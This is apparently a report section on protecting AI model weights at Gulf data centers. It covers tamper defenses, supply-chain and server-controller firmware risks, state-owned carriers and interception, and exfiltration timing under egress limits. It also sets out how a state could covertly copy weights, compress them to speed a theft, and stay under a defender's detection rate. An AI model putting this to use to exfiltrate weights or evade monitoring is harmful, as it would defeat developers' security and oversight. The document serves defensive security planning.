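Many companies rent space in shared data centers, which make up more than 90 percent of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, according to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026). An American company's servers may be inches from a Chinese tenant's, and landlords rarely say who else is renting. Short-term contractors constantly replace machines, so a neighbor or a technician could plant a device nearby or swap a part. Shah and Feldman think such tampering is much easier overseas, where American regulators have little reach.

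Their main worry is China, but in a Gulf data center the neighboring tenant could just as well be a ministry or a state-owned company, with an ordinary lease and its own staff coming and going at night. The state could then get within a few feet of the lab's racks without a warrant or a false fire alarm.

Being close to a machine also helps with side-channel attacks, such as picking up its radio emissions. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against these attacks, and that outsiders can hardly check because the designs are secret. Such an attack is more likely to yield an encryption key than terabytes of weights, so the spy would still need the encrypted file. In a shared building, storage may be shared too, which could make that file easier to reach.

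A January 2025 US rule would have required companies to keep weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead. A lab can still require separate servers and a building to itself in its contract. The Abu Dhabi campus is large enough for that, but older cloud sites and small inference sites are less likely to offer it.

### Seizure and covert copying

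A government that openly seized a data center would get the chips but might not get the weights. Unplugging a server to move it clears its memory, and the drives hold only encrypted files. If the keys are abroad, the developer can refuse to send them again. The US government would know about the seizure the same day. The host government would have billions of dollars' worth of chips without spare parts or software updates, and would be very unlikely to get any more American chips.

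Copying the weights covertly is worth much more to the host government than seizing the machines openly. The site keeps running, the developer keeps installing newer models, and the host can copy each of them without facing sanctions as long as the theft goes unnoticed. A government that wanted the weights but also wanted to keep its American partners would therefore choose a covert copy. Open seizure makes sense mainly when relations have already collapsed or the United States is about to switch the service off.

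Developers could easily overlook a middle case, in which soldiers take over the building and leave everything on. The running machines would already have their keys, so keeping the keys in California would not protect those machines. They would go on answering requests, and the host's specialists could take their time working on them.

### Which defenses hold

| Defense | Against secret visits by the host | Against an open takeover |
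|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident racks and seals | Useful if the inspectors come from abroad | No help |
| Sensors that report abroad | Good while the connection works | A few minutes' warning |
| Confidential computing | Stops administrators, but is weak against equipment on the board | Little help if the machines stay on |
| Keys held abroad | Little help once a machine is running | Strong for machines that lose power |
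| Automatic key destruction | Strong if the sensors notice | Strong if it also clears the GPUs |
| SL5 construction | Strong against listening from outside, weaker against entry | Delay only |

The SL5 draft has the most detailed building rules. Thiergart and colleagues want rooms with an unbroken barrier of walls, floor and ceiling and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Shielding would keep radio signals in, and filtered power would hide what the machines are doing. They would also ban wireless devices. People would enter through a small vestibule with two interlocking doors, to stop anyone slipping in behind someone else. The racks that hold the weights would have their own shielded enclosures, and cables leaving the protected area would run through hardened, alarmed conduit.

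Shielding protects against a host state's antennas as well as anyone else's, provided that the local builders installed it honestly. Rules that depend on people are less reliable against a host state. The standards that the draft borrows from US intelligence agencies require someone to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. That is enough time for friendly police to arrive in Virginia, but in Abu Dhabi the police who arrive may be colleagues of the people who set off the alarm.

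The better approach is for the machines to erase their encryption keys automatically when they detect tampering. A key is only a few dozen bytes, so a device can erase it almost instantly, whereas overwriting terabytes on thousands of drives takes hours. The security modules that banks use for payments already erase their keys if someone opens the case. An AI server could do the same when a sensor detects an open rack, an unexpected movement or a cut cable. It would also have to reset its GPUs, because the weights in their memory stay readable after the key is gone.

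False alarms would cause little disruption at an inference site. The encrypted file would still be on the drives, so the developer could check the cameras, send a new key and have the model running again fairly soon. A training run would also lose its progress since the last saved copy.

Nobody seems to sell tamper protection for a whole AI cluster. Gekker and colleagues list a tamper-proof weight module as a priority, but it still has to be designed and built, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that chipmakers need years to add new security features. In the meantime, a lab could fit the racks with sensors that cut the power when they detect tampering. This would be crude, but it would clear the memory.

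If the keys are held abroad and the servers shut down automatically, a developer could probably keep the host from getting its weights in an open takeover, even with today's hardware. Secret visits are much harder to stop. If the host's people can repeatedly reach running servers without a trusted witness, they would probably get the weights eventually, because the cheap attacks of 2025 still work and have no fix. The developer's best chance is to notice an early attempt, which requires sensors the host can't silence and someone on site whom the host can't easily order to leave.

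A developer can also make each key expire after a few hours unless its office abroad renews it. This would limit how long soldiers could access the weights by leaving the machines on, as long as the machines cleared their memory when the key expired. But the renewals have to reach Abu Dhabi over cables that Iran may attack and the Emirati authorities can disconnect. If the keys last one hour, a longer break in the connection takes down every ministry and hospital that depends on the model. Week-long keys would tolerate longer breaks, but they would also give the host up to a week with running machines.

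## Hardware, construction and maintenance suppliers

A host government could tamper with a server before it is running in a guarded hall. Freight companies, customs officers and warehouse staff may have the server for weeks before then, and local contractors will handle its parts for years afterwards. In Abu Dhabi, a company in a group controlled by the president's brother is also building the data center.

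### From the factory to the scrap heap

Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, and contract manufacturers in Asia and North America assemble them into servers and racks. Gulf companies have no part in this, so the host state gets its first chance when the crates land. The partners in Stargate UAE have not published their delivery arrangements, but the usual stages look like this:

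| Stage | Who handles the equipment | The host's opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Chipmakers and server makers | Almost none |
| Freight | Airlines and freight forwarders | Some, if the carrier is state-owned |
| Customs | The host's own officers | Good; they can open crates and need not explain a delay |
| Local warehouse | A logistics company or the site operator | Good; racks may wait weeks for a hall to be ready |
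| Installation | Electricians, pipe fitters, the server maker's engineers | Moderate; the hall is crowded, and the weights have not arrived |
| Repair | Technicians and contractors | Very good; the weights are on site, and the work never stops |
| Disposal | Recyclers, and makers that take back faulty parts | Small, if the drives are encrypted |

Someone tampering with hardware has more privacy and time at customs or in a warehouse than in a working data hall. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe NSA teams intercepting shipments of network equipment, planting devices in them and sending the boxes on. Project Raven's gift laptops were a small-scale version of this. A rack of AI servers is a harder target, since it weighs more than a tonne and the buyer knows exactly what should be inside. But the host could target almost any rack at an inference site, because nearly all of them will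 eventually hold at least part of a model.

Repairs probably give the host state its best opportunity to tamper with hardware. The short-term contractors whom Shah and Feldman worry about could replace a basic component with one altered to send information elsewhere. An installer gets one chance to do this, while a maintenance contractor may come back every week. Spare parts also arrive through a separate supply chain, and an operator that needs a part the same day will take it from a local warehouse.

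A retired server contains less worth stealing, because its AI chips no longer hold the weights. But small memory chips on its circuit boards can keep settings, logs and sometimes passwords. Manufacturers often want faulty parts back under warranty, so those parts leave the building and go through customs again.

### The small computer inside the server

Nearly every server contains a second, smaller computer called a baseboard management controller (BMC), which administrators use to restart the machine, install updates or check temperatures remotely. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) explains that these controllers run separately from the server's operating system, even when the server is off. The NSA calls their built-in software (firmware) "highly privileged" and warns that attackers could use it to control a server while bypassing the usual security tools.

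The controller is therefore an attractive place to tamper with a server in transit. Wiping the drives and installing fresh software on arrival doesn't change the controller's firmware. *A Historic First*, a blog post by the firmware security company Eclypsium, describes a 2019 demonstration on rented cloud servers in which malicious firmware stayed in place when the next customer took over the machine.

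Attackers have also used controllers to break in remotely. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in controller software that the American company AMI supplies to many server makers. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the flaw's entry in the US government's public catalogue, explains that an attacker could bypass the login remotely, which could expose data and disrupt the server. On June 25 CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of flaws with evidence of active exploitation. According to Eclypsium, it was the first controller flaw on that list. CISA did not identify the attackers or their victims, so the listing is good evidence that somebody used the flaw, but not that anyone used it against an AI data center.

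Companies often neglect these controllers. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) reports on two scans by HD Moore, the head of the security company runZero. The first found more than 86,000 controllers exposed to the public internet. 54 percent of them had at least one critical flaw, and as many as 75,000 still had a password weakness that dates from 2013. The second scan, inside corporate networks, is more relevant to the Gulf, because a frontier lab should never expose a controller to the internet, but a contractor who works in the building may be able to reach the internal network. Nearly 29 percent of the 126,761 controllers in that scan had a critical flaw.

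AI servers rely on the same technology. Nvidia's security team examined a controller firmware package common in modern data centers, found 18 flaws and developed nine working exploits. It also helped AMI fix the flaws. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* recommends isolating the controllers on their own network, logging their activity and asking vendors how they build and test the firmware.

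Confidential computing should stop a hostile controller from reading weights in protected memory, but the first racks in Abu Dhabi may not have it. Without it, the American operator would depend on keeping the building's staff off the controllers' network. However, the people who run the cooling need to know how hot the servers are. A link that physically carries data in only one direction would give them the temperatures without letting them send commands.

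### Khazna and the building

Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is developing Stargate UAE, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). G42 and the Emirati telecom group e& formed Khazna in October 2021 by merging their data center businesses. Blackridge Research's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project* says the merger made Khazna the largest data center provider in the UAE.

A G42 statement in TechNode Global's *G42 Provides Update on Construction of Stargate UAE AI Infrastructure Cluster* describes Khazna's "design-to-build approach", which runs from concept to execution and includes the mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems. Khazna so probably knows where the ducts, cables and doors are better than its American tenants do.

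Khazna also brings in other companies. At its 100-megawatt site in Ajman, another emirate, London-based Laing O'Rourke is the builder and Etihad Water & Electricity, a state utility, supplies the power, according to MEED's *Khazna expects to build more 100MW-scale data centres*. In Gulf News' *Khazna to add 1 GW data centre capacity across key markets*, a Khazna executive said its projects have thousands of people on site and cost around $10 million per megawatt. At that price, the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would cost about $10 billion to build, or a third of the planned $30 billion. Most of the rest is presumably for chips.

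| Part of the building | What a builder could leave behind | How it might help a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Walls and floors | Microphones, unrecorded ducts | Overheard know-how; a hidden path for a cable |
| Data cabling | A tap | Direct access to any unencrypted traffic |
| Power and cooling | Control systems with remote access | A way into any network they share with the servers |
| Locks and cameras | Spare credentials, hidden accounts | Entry without a record; a view of screens and keyboards |

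IAPS lists tampering with cables, cooling or power systems before installation among the attack techniques that the industry neglects. Vetting thousands of construction workers is impractical, and most of them leave before the model weights arrive. The operator can reduce the risk more by inspecting what the workers built and installed.

A new American embassy in Moscow showed how hard it is to remove bugs from finished walls. Soviet workers built it partly from concrete sections that they had cast elsewhere without American supervision. The Americans stopped work in 1985 after finding listening devices in the structure, and diplomats did not move in until 2000, after American crews had rebuilt the top floors. Political arguments over what to do with the building caused much of the delay.

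Khazna also uses prefabricated parts. In October 2025, G42 said that key modular components had entered production and that the project had bought all the equipment with long delivery times. If the American partners had no inspectors in the factories by then, they missed the easiest chance to check the first phase. IAPS points out that adding security features later is more complicated and expensive than designing them in. But the UAE's plan to disperse the rest of the campus gives labs another chance, because they can set conditions for buildings that nobody has designed yet.

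### What the precedents prove

In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China had paid for the building and helped install its computer systems. *AI Geoeconomics* (Collins and Bronk, 2025), a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, recounts how technicians noticed in January 2017 that the servers were unusually busy between midnight and 2 a.m., and how inspectors found microphones under desks and in the walls in July.

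Le Monde relied on anonymous sources, and CNN (2018) reported that China and the African Union both denied the story. The Union's denial is fairly weak evidence because it had good relations with China to protect. According to Privacy International's *China spies on African Union Addis Ababa headquarter*, the Union then bought its own servers, declined China's offer to configure them and began encrypting all its communications. These steps would make sense if the Union believed the story. The transfers probably happened, but nobody has published technical proof. In 2020, hackers took security camera footage from the same headquarters. Investigators suspected the hackers were Chinese, but according to CCDCOE's *African Union headquarters hack (2020)*, it is unclear whether the two cases are linked.

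The evidence is far better for Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. American and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its devices so that the two services could read customers' messages. According to SecurityWeek, about 120 countries were customers, including Iran, India and Pakistan. GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, investigated after journalists obtained an internal American history of the operation. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), finds that the history is undoubtedly authentic, although some of the Swiss details in the history are wrong.

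Swiss federal police had investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 and failed to establish who owned it, although Swiss military intelligence already knew. A lab that checks a supplier's nationality and registered owners could also fail to identify the real owner. The committee believes that the Swiss authorities never received weakened machines, and stresses that they could inspect the devices and influence their design. It concludes that the authorities can do this only with suppliers that develop and make their products in Switzerland.

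The UAE can't weaken Nvidia's chips in this way, but it has its own security industry, including Katim, DarkMatter's successor. A lab in Abu Dhabi should not buy its encryption from these companies, however good their products are.

The most famous allegation about tampered servers is unconfirmed. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had put tiny spy chips on circuit boards from the American server maker Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Such an attack is technically possible, but the story isn't evidence that anyone has carried one out.

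### Keeping the chain closed

An American operator can handle most of this supply chain without relying on local companies. Numbered seals and photographs of each rack would let staff in Abu Dhabi see whether anyone had opened it on the way. Customs officers have a legal right to look inside, and seals can't stop them, but seals do make it hard to look secretly. If officers started breaking seals routinely, the seals would become useless, so the operator should insist on having someone present whenever a crate is opened.

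Inspectors can also compare some or all of the machines with a reference machine. If the first phase of Stargate UAE holds 100,000 chips, at 72 per rack, it would need about 1,400 racks. If two people need a day to check each rack, ten pairs could finish in about seven months. Their pay would cost a few million dollars, very little for a project of this size, and they could do much of the work during installation. They would be more likely to catch an added device than a change inside a chip.

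Signed firmware protects against changes that inspectors can't see, because the machine rejects firmware without the maker's digital signature. Signing does not help when the maker's own firmware has a flaw, as AMI's did. The operator still has to install fixes quickly and verify the controller's firmware when a server arrives and after every repair.

Local crews can build the outer structure, but the operator should use its own vetted installers for the data halls and their cabling. It also needs a locked store of spare parts inside the area it controls. For the first phase, spares worth 2 percent of the computing equipment would tie up about $80 million. The operator should shred failed drives on site in front of two witnesses, even if the manufacturer charges extra for drives that aren't returned. Encryption protects the data on any drive that leaves the site unshredded.

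With these measures in place, the host would have to get past several checks to plant a device. It would also be taking a political risk, because a hidden device is physical evidence and few organizations would have had the chance to install it. A host government that can recruit an administrator would probably prefer to do that. But the host might keep the data center even if a device were discovered. Collins and Bronk quote Simeon Gilding, a former head of offensive cyber missions at Australia's signals intelligence agency, who asked with colleagues what they could do if they could give orders to a 5G equipment supplier. They concluded that they could plausibly deny everything, and that it would be too late to reverse billions of dollars of investment. A lab with a finished campus in Abu Dhabi would have similar difficulty reversing its investment.

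### The shelved rule on Chinese equipment

American policy on data center hardware has focused on China. The Commerce Department drafted restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for US data centers, but the Trump administration put them on hold. Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) reported the decision on February 12, citing Reuters.

*US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, a Reuters story carried by The Standard, relies on anonymous sources, who linked the decision to the October 2025 trade truce and a presidential summit planned for April. Under the truce, China had promised to delay export restrictions on rare-earth minerals. Two sources said leaders had told the staff responsible for foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". The Commerce Department replied that it was actively using its powers against such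 threats. David Feith, a former Trump official, warned that American data centers could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty". Shah and Feldman still described the measure as shelved in September.

The US government has since acted on some individual products. In July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced a ban on imports of Chinese power inverters, which Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026) describes as a key part of the electricity supply for AI data centers. But the FCC's new equipment certification rules left out optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light so that servers can exchange data over fiber. Chinese companies shipped about two thirds of the world's supply in 2025, according to Kwon's *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (2026), which reports the industry's relief at the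 exemption. Microsoft has lobbied against a possible import ban, and an industry group said a ban could halt data center construction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*.

The shelved rule was for data centers in the United States, which also contain Chinese components, according to the consultancy Gladstone AI. It would not have covered Abu Dhabi, where G42 used Huawei equipment before promising to remove it. IAPS suggests that the Commerce Department could also discourage Chinese parts through its chip export licenses, which would cover foreign sites. Even a strict ban on Chinese parts would not stop an Emirati contractor from tampering with the machines, so a lab would still need its own rules on who may deliver, install and repair them.

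## State-owned carriers, lawful interception and moving weights out

Almost all network traffic into or out of a data center in Abu Dhabi will cross a network that the Emirati state controls. Saudi Arabia is similar because the fund behind Humain also owns most of the country's main carrier. But these carriers can't read well-encrypted traffic, and they are more useful for watching customers than for stealing weights, since a government that wants a file from a building on its own soil doesn't have to send it abroad.

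### From the campus to the sea

OpenAI and Oracle will operate Stargate UAE, and Cisco is supplying network connections and security, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a statement on the website of Emirati president Mohamed bin Zayed. Outside the data center, a telecom carrier takes the traffic across the country to a landing station, where subsea cables come ashore. The technology site tbreak notes that Etisalat and du hold the UAE's two public telecom licenses.

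| Carrier | State's share | Link to the AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Etisalat, UAE | 60 percent, through the Emirates Investment Authority | Shares a director with G42's cloud company |
| du, UAE | 50.12 percent through the same fund, and about 2.5 percent through Mubadala | Will land two new subsea cables |
| stc, Saudi Arabia | 62 percent, through the PIF | Its subsidiary center3 will connect Humain's data centers |

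The state fund appoints seven of the eleven directors of e&, Etisalat's parent group, according to e&'s *Corporate Governance Report 2025*. One of them, Mansoor Almansoori, chairs G42's Core42. In March 2025, Etisalat sold G42 its 40 percent stake in Khazna, the G42 company developing Stargate UAE, for $2.2 billion.

The figure for the share in du comes from Reddy in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad. Mubadala, another Emirati state fund, also held about 10 percent of du but sold three quarters of that stake in 2025 (Varghese, *du raises Dh3.15 billion in secondary share sale on 'strong investor appetite'*). In Saudi Arabia, stc reports that the PIF owns 62 percent of the company, and TelecomTV's *STC unit lands major AI infrastructure connectivity deal* describes the agreement between center3 and Humain.

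A government that licenses a carrier can usually get its cooperation without owning shares in it. But a privately owned carrier might at least challenge an improper order in court. It is hard to imagine a carrier doing so when the state appoints most of its board.

Many of the cables beyond the landing stations are in trouble. Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf’s AI boom is driving the race to control the data*, cites research that over 90 percent of the traffic between Europe and Asia passes through Egypt and the Red Sea, where Houthi attacks have effectively stopped cable construction since 2024. The Gulf carriers are therefore building other routes:

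- Fibre in the Gulf (FIG), a cable led by Qatar's Ooredoo, is due in late 2027 and would link seven Gulf countries, with a land route through Iraq and Turkey to Europe. According to Converge Digest's *Ooredoo and du advance 720 Tbps FIG subsea cable plans*, it will come ashore in the UAE at a du station. Cable ships currently can't work inside the Strait of Hormuz.
- SilkLink, an $800 million stc project, would cross Syria to the Mediterranean.
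- WorldLink, planned by an Iraqi-Emirati consortium, would run from the UAE through Iraq to Turkey.
- The SING cable to India and Singapore will land at du's station in Kalba, according to tbreak's *SING cable diversifies UAE's digital connectivity beyond traditional Red Sea routes*. Kalba is on the Gulf of Oman, so ships can reach it without passing through Hormuz.

More cable routes make it less likely that a war will cut off a data center and block the alarms and key renewals that its American operator sends over the same cables. More routes also give more governments a chance to tap the traffic. None of these cables would slow a thief down. At its full planned capacity of 720 terabits a second, the FIG cable could carry a terabyte of weights in about a hundredth of a second.

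### Can an American operator have its own line?

An American operator can lease capacity in the UAE, but it probably can't own an independent route out of the country without the regulator's consent.

The telecom law, in the English text published by the regulator, TDRA (*Federal Law by Decree No. (3) of 2003*, 2022), defines a private network as one that exclusively serves "one person or a group of persons who have a common ownership". A cable between two of Oracle's own halls would fit that definition. A network shared by OpenAI, Oracle and G42 might not, since they have different owners. The law also counts "leased circuits, domestic and international data networks" among telecom services, and lets TDRA's board add to the list of activities that need a license.

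In the UAE, Article 37 requires a license for any service over a public network, according to Pinsent Masons' *Telecoms regulation in the UAE*. Foreign providers have to contract with a licensed operator for the last stretch to the customer, an arrangement DLA Piper also describes. An American company cannot buy control of Etisalat or du, because foreigners may own at most 49 percent of either carrier, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

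The best realistic option is dark fiber, which the carrier installs and the customer runs with its own equipment. The carrier could still tap or cut the fiber, but it wouldn't handle the traffic in its own switches. The Stargate partners have published little about their connections, so it isn't clear whether they use dark fiber. Using both Etisalat and du would protect them if a digger or a drone damaged one carrier's lines, but not from a decision by the government, which controls both companies.

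Saudi customers have more carriers to choose from. center3 says its data centers are carrier-neutral, so tenants can connect to various national and international networks. But all these networks operate in the kingdom with the regulator's permission. A lab that wanted to avoid stc, the Saudi state's carrier, could use Mobily, but Mobily's largest shareholder is Etisalat, the Emirati state's carrier.

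Satellite links avoid the cables. Crowdfund Insider's *UAE Grants Starlink 10-Year License for Satellite Internet Services* reports that TDRA has licensed SpaceX's Starlink to run a public satellite network. A rooftop dish would be too slow for a busy AI service but fast enough for alarms and encryption keys, which are tiny. TDRA could withdraw the license or the army could jam the signal, but either would be very visible.

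### What officials can demand

Lawful interception laws require carriers to give the state access to communications. Democracies have them too, including the United States, where carriers have had to build their networks since 1994 so that police can tap them with a court order. The Gulf systems differ mainly in who approves the tap and whether anyone can object.

| Law | What it provides |
|---|---|
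| UAE constitution, Article 31 | Secrecy of communications, but only as other laws allow |
| UAE criminal procedure law | Prosecutors can order the recording of communications when an investigation requires it |
| UAE cybercrime law (2021), Article 10 | Prison or a fine of 500,000 to 2 million dirhams for disguising an internet address to commit or hide a crime |
| UAE data protection law (2021) | Does not cover personal data held by security and judicial authorities |
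| Saudi criminal procedure law | The head of the public prosecution can order wiretaps for ten days at a time, with renewals |
| Saudi cybercrime law (2007), Article 14 | The telecom regulator gives security agencies technical support in investigations |
| Saudi personal data law | Companies may disclose data to public bodies for security purposes |

The published statutes probably don't include every interception duty that Emirati carriers have. According to a 2026 legal guide from Chambers, the 2003 law still governs Emirati telecoms, and TDRA sets the conditions of each carrier's license. A regulator can put detailed interception duties in those conditions, or pass them on privately to a carrier owned by the same government.

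Setting up the data center in a free zone would not avoid these laws. The UAE's financial free zones have their own civil and commercial rules, but *United Arab Emirates Telecoms and Media* (2024) notes that federal criminal law applies in all of them.

These laws are much clearer about carriers than about a data center whose operator holds encryption keys. Encryption is legal for ordinary business, and TDRA has said companies may use virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links between their offices. It is less clear whether a prosecutor could order an American engineer in Abu Dhabi to hand over a key, but few engineers would want to contest such an order in an Emirati court. If nobody in the country has the key, officials can only put pressure on the company.

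In August 2010 the UAE announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's email, messaging and browsing services in October. The regulator objected that BlackBerry phones sent encrypted data straight to servers abroad, beyond the reach of Emirati law. Three days before the deadline, the regulator dropped the threat and said the services now complied with its rules. Neither side published the terms, so we don't know what BlackBerry gave up, if anything. A government could make a similar threat to an AI company, and the Stargate partners will have far more invested in the UAE than BlackBerry did.

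Data laws can also determine where companies store customer records. Crowell & Moring's *The Middle East’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence and Data Security* (2025) says the Saudi personal data law requires companies to store personal data in the kingdom and allows transfers abroad only under specific conditions. A lab may therefore not be allowed to store Saudi users' conversations in the United States instead.

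Interception systems are also targets for other countries' spies. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that they link to the Chinese state, had broken into several US carriers. By the end of the year the White House had counted at least nine. The hackers stole large numbers of call records, listened to calls by some politicians and officials, and copied information that American agencies had requested under court orders. The press reported that the hackers had reached the systems that carriers use for wiretaps. The equivalent systems at Etisalat and stc are probably not much safer. A lab should therefore assume that some foreign intelligence services can see whatever an Emirati carrier can see.

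### The Saudi "data embassy" proposal

Saudi Arabia has proposed exempting some data centers from its own law by treating them as data embassies. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* describes a data embassy as a data center in one country that operates under another's jurisdiction. Estonia set up the first one in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement, to keep copies of state records safe.

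The Saudi telecom regulator issued its draft Global AI Hub Law on April 14, 2025. According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), it would create three types of hub that could host a foreign entity's data and services under foreign law. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes the strongest type, a private hub that only the guest country operates. The second type would let companies run hubs with a foreign government's agreement, and the third would let a local provider host customers' data under a chosen foreign law.

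The consultation on the draft law closed in May 2025, and the draft was still under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), a blog post and so a fairly weak source. If the law passes, it would protect a lab against ordinary legal demands. For example, a Saudi prosecutor who wanted chat records might have to ask an American court for them.

It would do much less against spying. An intelligence service that bribes an administrator is already ignoring the law. Real embassies are also safer because each country wants its own diplomats in the other's capital left alone. Saudi Arabia has no data centers in Texas that the United States could threaten in return, although it has many other investments in America.

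### What encrypted traffic gives away

A carrier that handles properly encrypted traffic can see when data moves, how much moves and which addresses are at each end, but not the content.

The size and timing of encrypted traffic are still useful to an eavesdropper. A terabyte arriving from Texas overnight suggests that the lab has just installed a new model. The number of requests from a ministry or a bank shows how much it relies on the service. In 2025, Microsoft researchers described an attack called Whisper Leak, in which an eavesdropper could often tell whether an encrypted chatbot conversation was about a particular topic using only the sizes and timing of the data packets, which reflect the words the model produces. Several AI companies responded by adding random padding to their answers.

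An operator can hide most of this by sending everything between Abu Dhabi and the United States through one encrypted tunnel and keeping the flow constant with dummy data, which uses some extra bandwidth. The tunnel doesn't help with local customers, whose requests reach the campus over the carrier's network from identifiable homes and offices.

A carrier can also store encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, perhaps with a quantum computer. Modern connections use a fresh key for each session and then delete it, so stealing the server's long-term key doesn't unlock old recordings. Newer methods of agreeing on keys should also withstand quantum computers, and a lab should use them for anything that crosses the Gulf. Weights lose much of their value within a year or two, so old recordings of them would be of little use. Users' conversations can stay sensitive for longer, and a diplomat's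 questions to a chatbot could still be embarrassing in 2040.

### Getting around the encryption

Etisalat used a more direct method in July 2009, when it sent its more than 100,000 BlackBerry customers an update that it described as a service improvement. The update drained batteries quickly, which made customers and programmers suspicious. The programmers found that the software could forward copies of messages from the phone once somebody switched that function on. The software came from SS8, an American maker of interception equipment. BlackBerry's maker said that it had not authorized the update, called it surveillance software and released a tool to remove it. Etisalat insisted that the update was meant to fix network coverage problems.

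The carrier already handled every message these customers sent, but it couldn't read the encrypted ones in transit. Spying on the phones avoided that problem. A carrier using the same approach at an AI data center would have to get into the servers, or into the laptops and phones of people who use them, so the lab should never accept software or settings from its carrier.

A carrier could also get around encryption with a forged certificate. A certificate is a signed statement that an encryption key belongs to a particular website or server. Browsers accept certificates from many organizations, called certificate authorities. If one of them signed a false certificate, the carrier could pose as the website, then decrypt and read each message before passing it on.

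DarkMatter, the Emirati company that took over Project Raven's hacking team, applied to Mozilla in 2017 to become a trusted certificate authority. It could already issue certificates through another authority, QuoVadis. In July 2019, after Reuters had exposed the hacking, Mozilla rejected the application and made Firefox stop trusting the certificates DarkMatter already issued. Google soon did the same for Chrome and Android. Nobody had shown that DarkMatter had forged a certificate, and the company denied the hacking reports, but Mozilla judged the risk to its users too great to wait for proof.

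A lab can make forged certificates useless on its own links by having its servers accept only certificates that the lab has signed. It has less control over its customers' computers. If an Emirati ministry installs its own certificate authority on staff laptops, as many large employers do, it can read everything its staff type into a chatbot. The lab can't prevent this, but the ministry gains access only to its own employees' conversations.

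A carrier can also disconnect the site, perhaps during a visit that the government doesn't want the operator to see. Ideally, the alarms, camera feeds and key renewals would travel in the same encrypted tunnel as the customers' traffic. The carrier then couldn't tell them apart, and could block the alarms only by cutting the whole connection. A satellite link would make cutting the connection less effective.

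### How long a theft takes

IAPS lists three network routes for stolen weights: the main network that serves customers, the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines, and covert channels. How long a theft takes depends on the size of the file and how fast the thief can send it without being noticed. A one-terabyte file, such as a model with a trillion one-byte weights, takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second.

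| Speed | Full file (1 terabyte) | Compressed file (144 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 13 days |

A single server in a modern data center can send more than 10 gigabits a second, so without limits the theft could be over before anyone had read the first alert. A limit of one megabit a second, which is too slow for a good video call, would give the developer three months to notice.

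The last column uses a result from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Companies need compressed models to run quickly, which limits how small they can make them. A thief can shrink the file much further and repair the damage afterwards with some retraining. Brown and colleagues reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After retraining on about 0.01 percent as much text as the original developer had used, the model lost 1.6 percent on a standard test of knowledge. They report 16-fold compression from a file with two bytes per weight, but a file that already uses one byte per weight would shrink about sevenfold.

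This is far from certain to work on a frontier model. In a second experiment, compressing a model with 7 billion weights lowered its score on the same knowledge test from around 70 to 48.5. That model got much less retraining, which may explain the drop. The paper's highest figures, of 100-fold compression or more, come from measuring how closely the compressed weights match the originals in larger models, not from using those models. Still, developers should assume that a patient thief can cut the transfer time several-fold.

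Brown and colleagues also give a simple formula for the chance that a thief goes undetected for *T* days: (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the defender's probability of detecting the thief on any given day. If *p* is 1 percent, a 93-day theft succeeds 39 percent of the time and a 13-day theft 88 percent. Real detection is less regular, but the formula shows why a thief would want to finish quickly.

### Egress limits

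An egress limit caps how much data may leave a secured network in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, however clever the attack. The limit therefore works even if the thief controls the servers, as long as a separate, secure device enforces it.

Anthropic limits how much data can leave its systems. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* describes these limits as "preliminary" and says they help the company's security team spot and block unusual traffic. Anthropic hopes eventually to set them so low that even a thief with deep access to its systems would find it very hard to finish moving the weights out before being caught. To set the limits, the company also had to find out where its data was going. According to press reports from 2025, OpenAI blocks outgoing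 connections unless they have been approved, which restricts where data can go but not necessarily how much. RAND's SL4 also requires hardware limits on output.

The limit can't be lower than what customers need. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives about 10 pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. Ten million users, close to the population of the UAE, would receive 300 gigabytes a day, an average of only 28 megabits a second. If a thief could use 1 percent of that unnoticed, stealing a terabyte would take 11 months, or about seven weeks with the compression described above.

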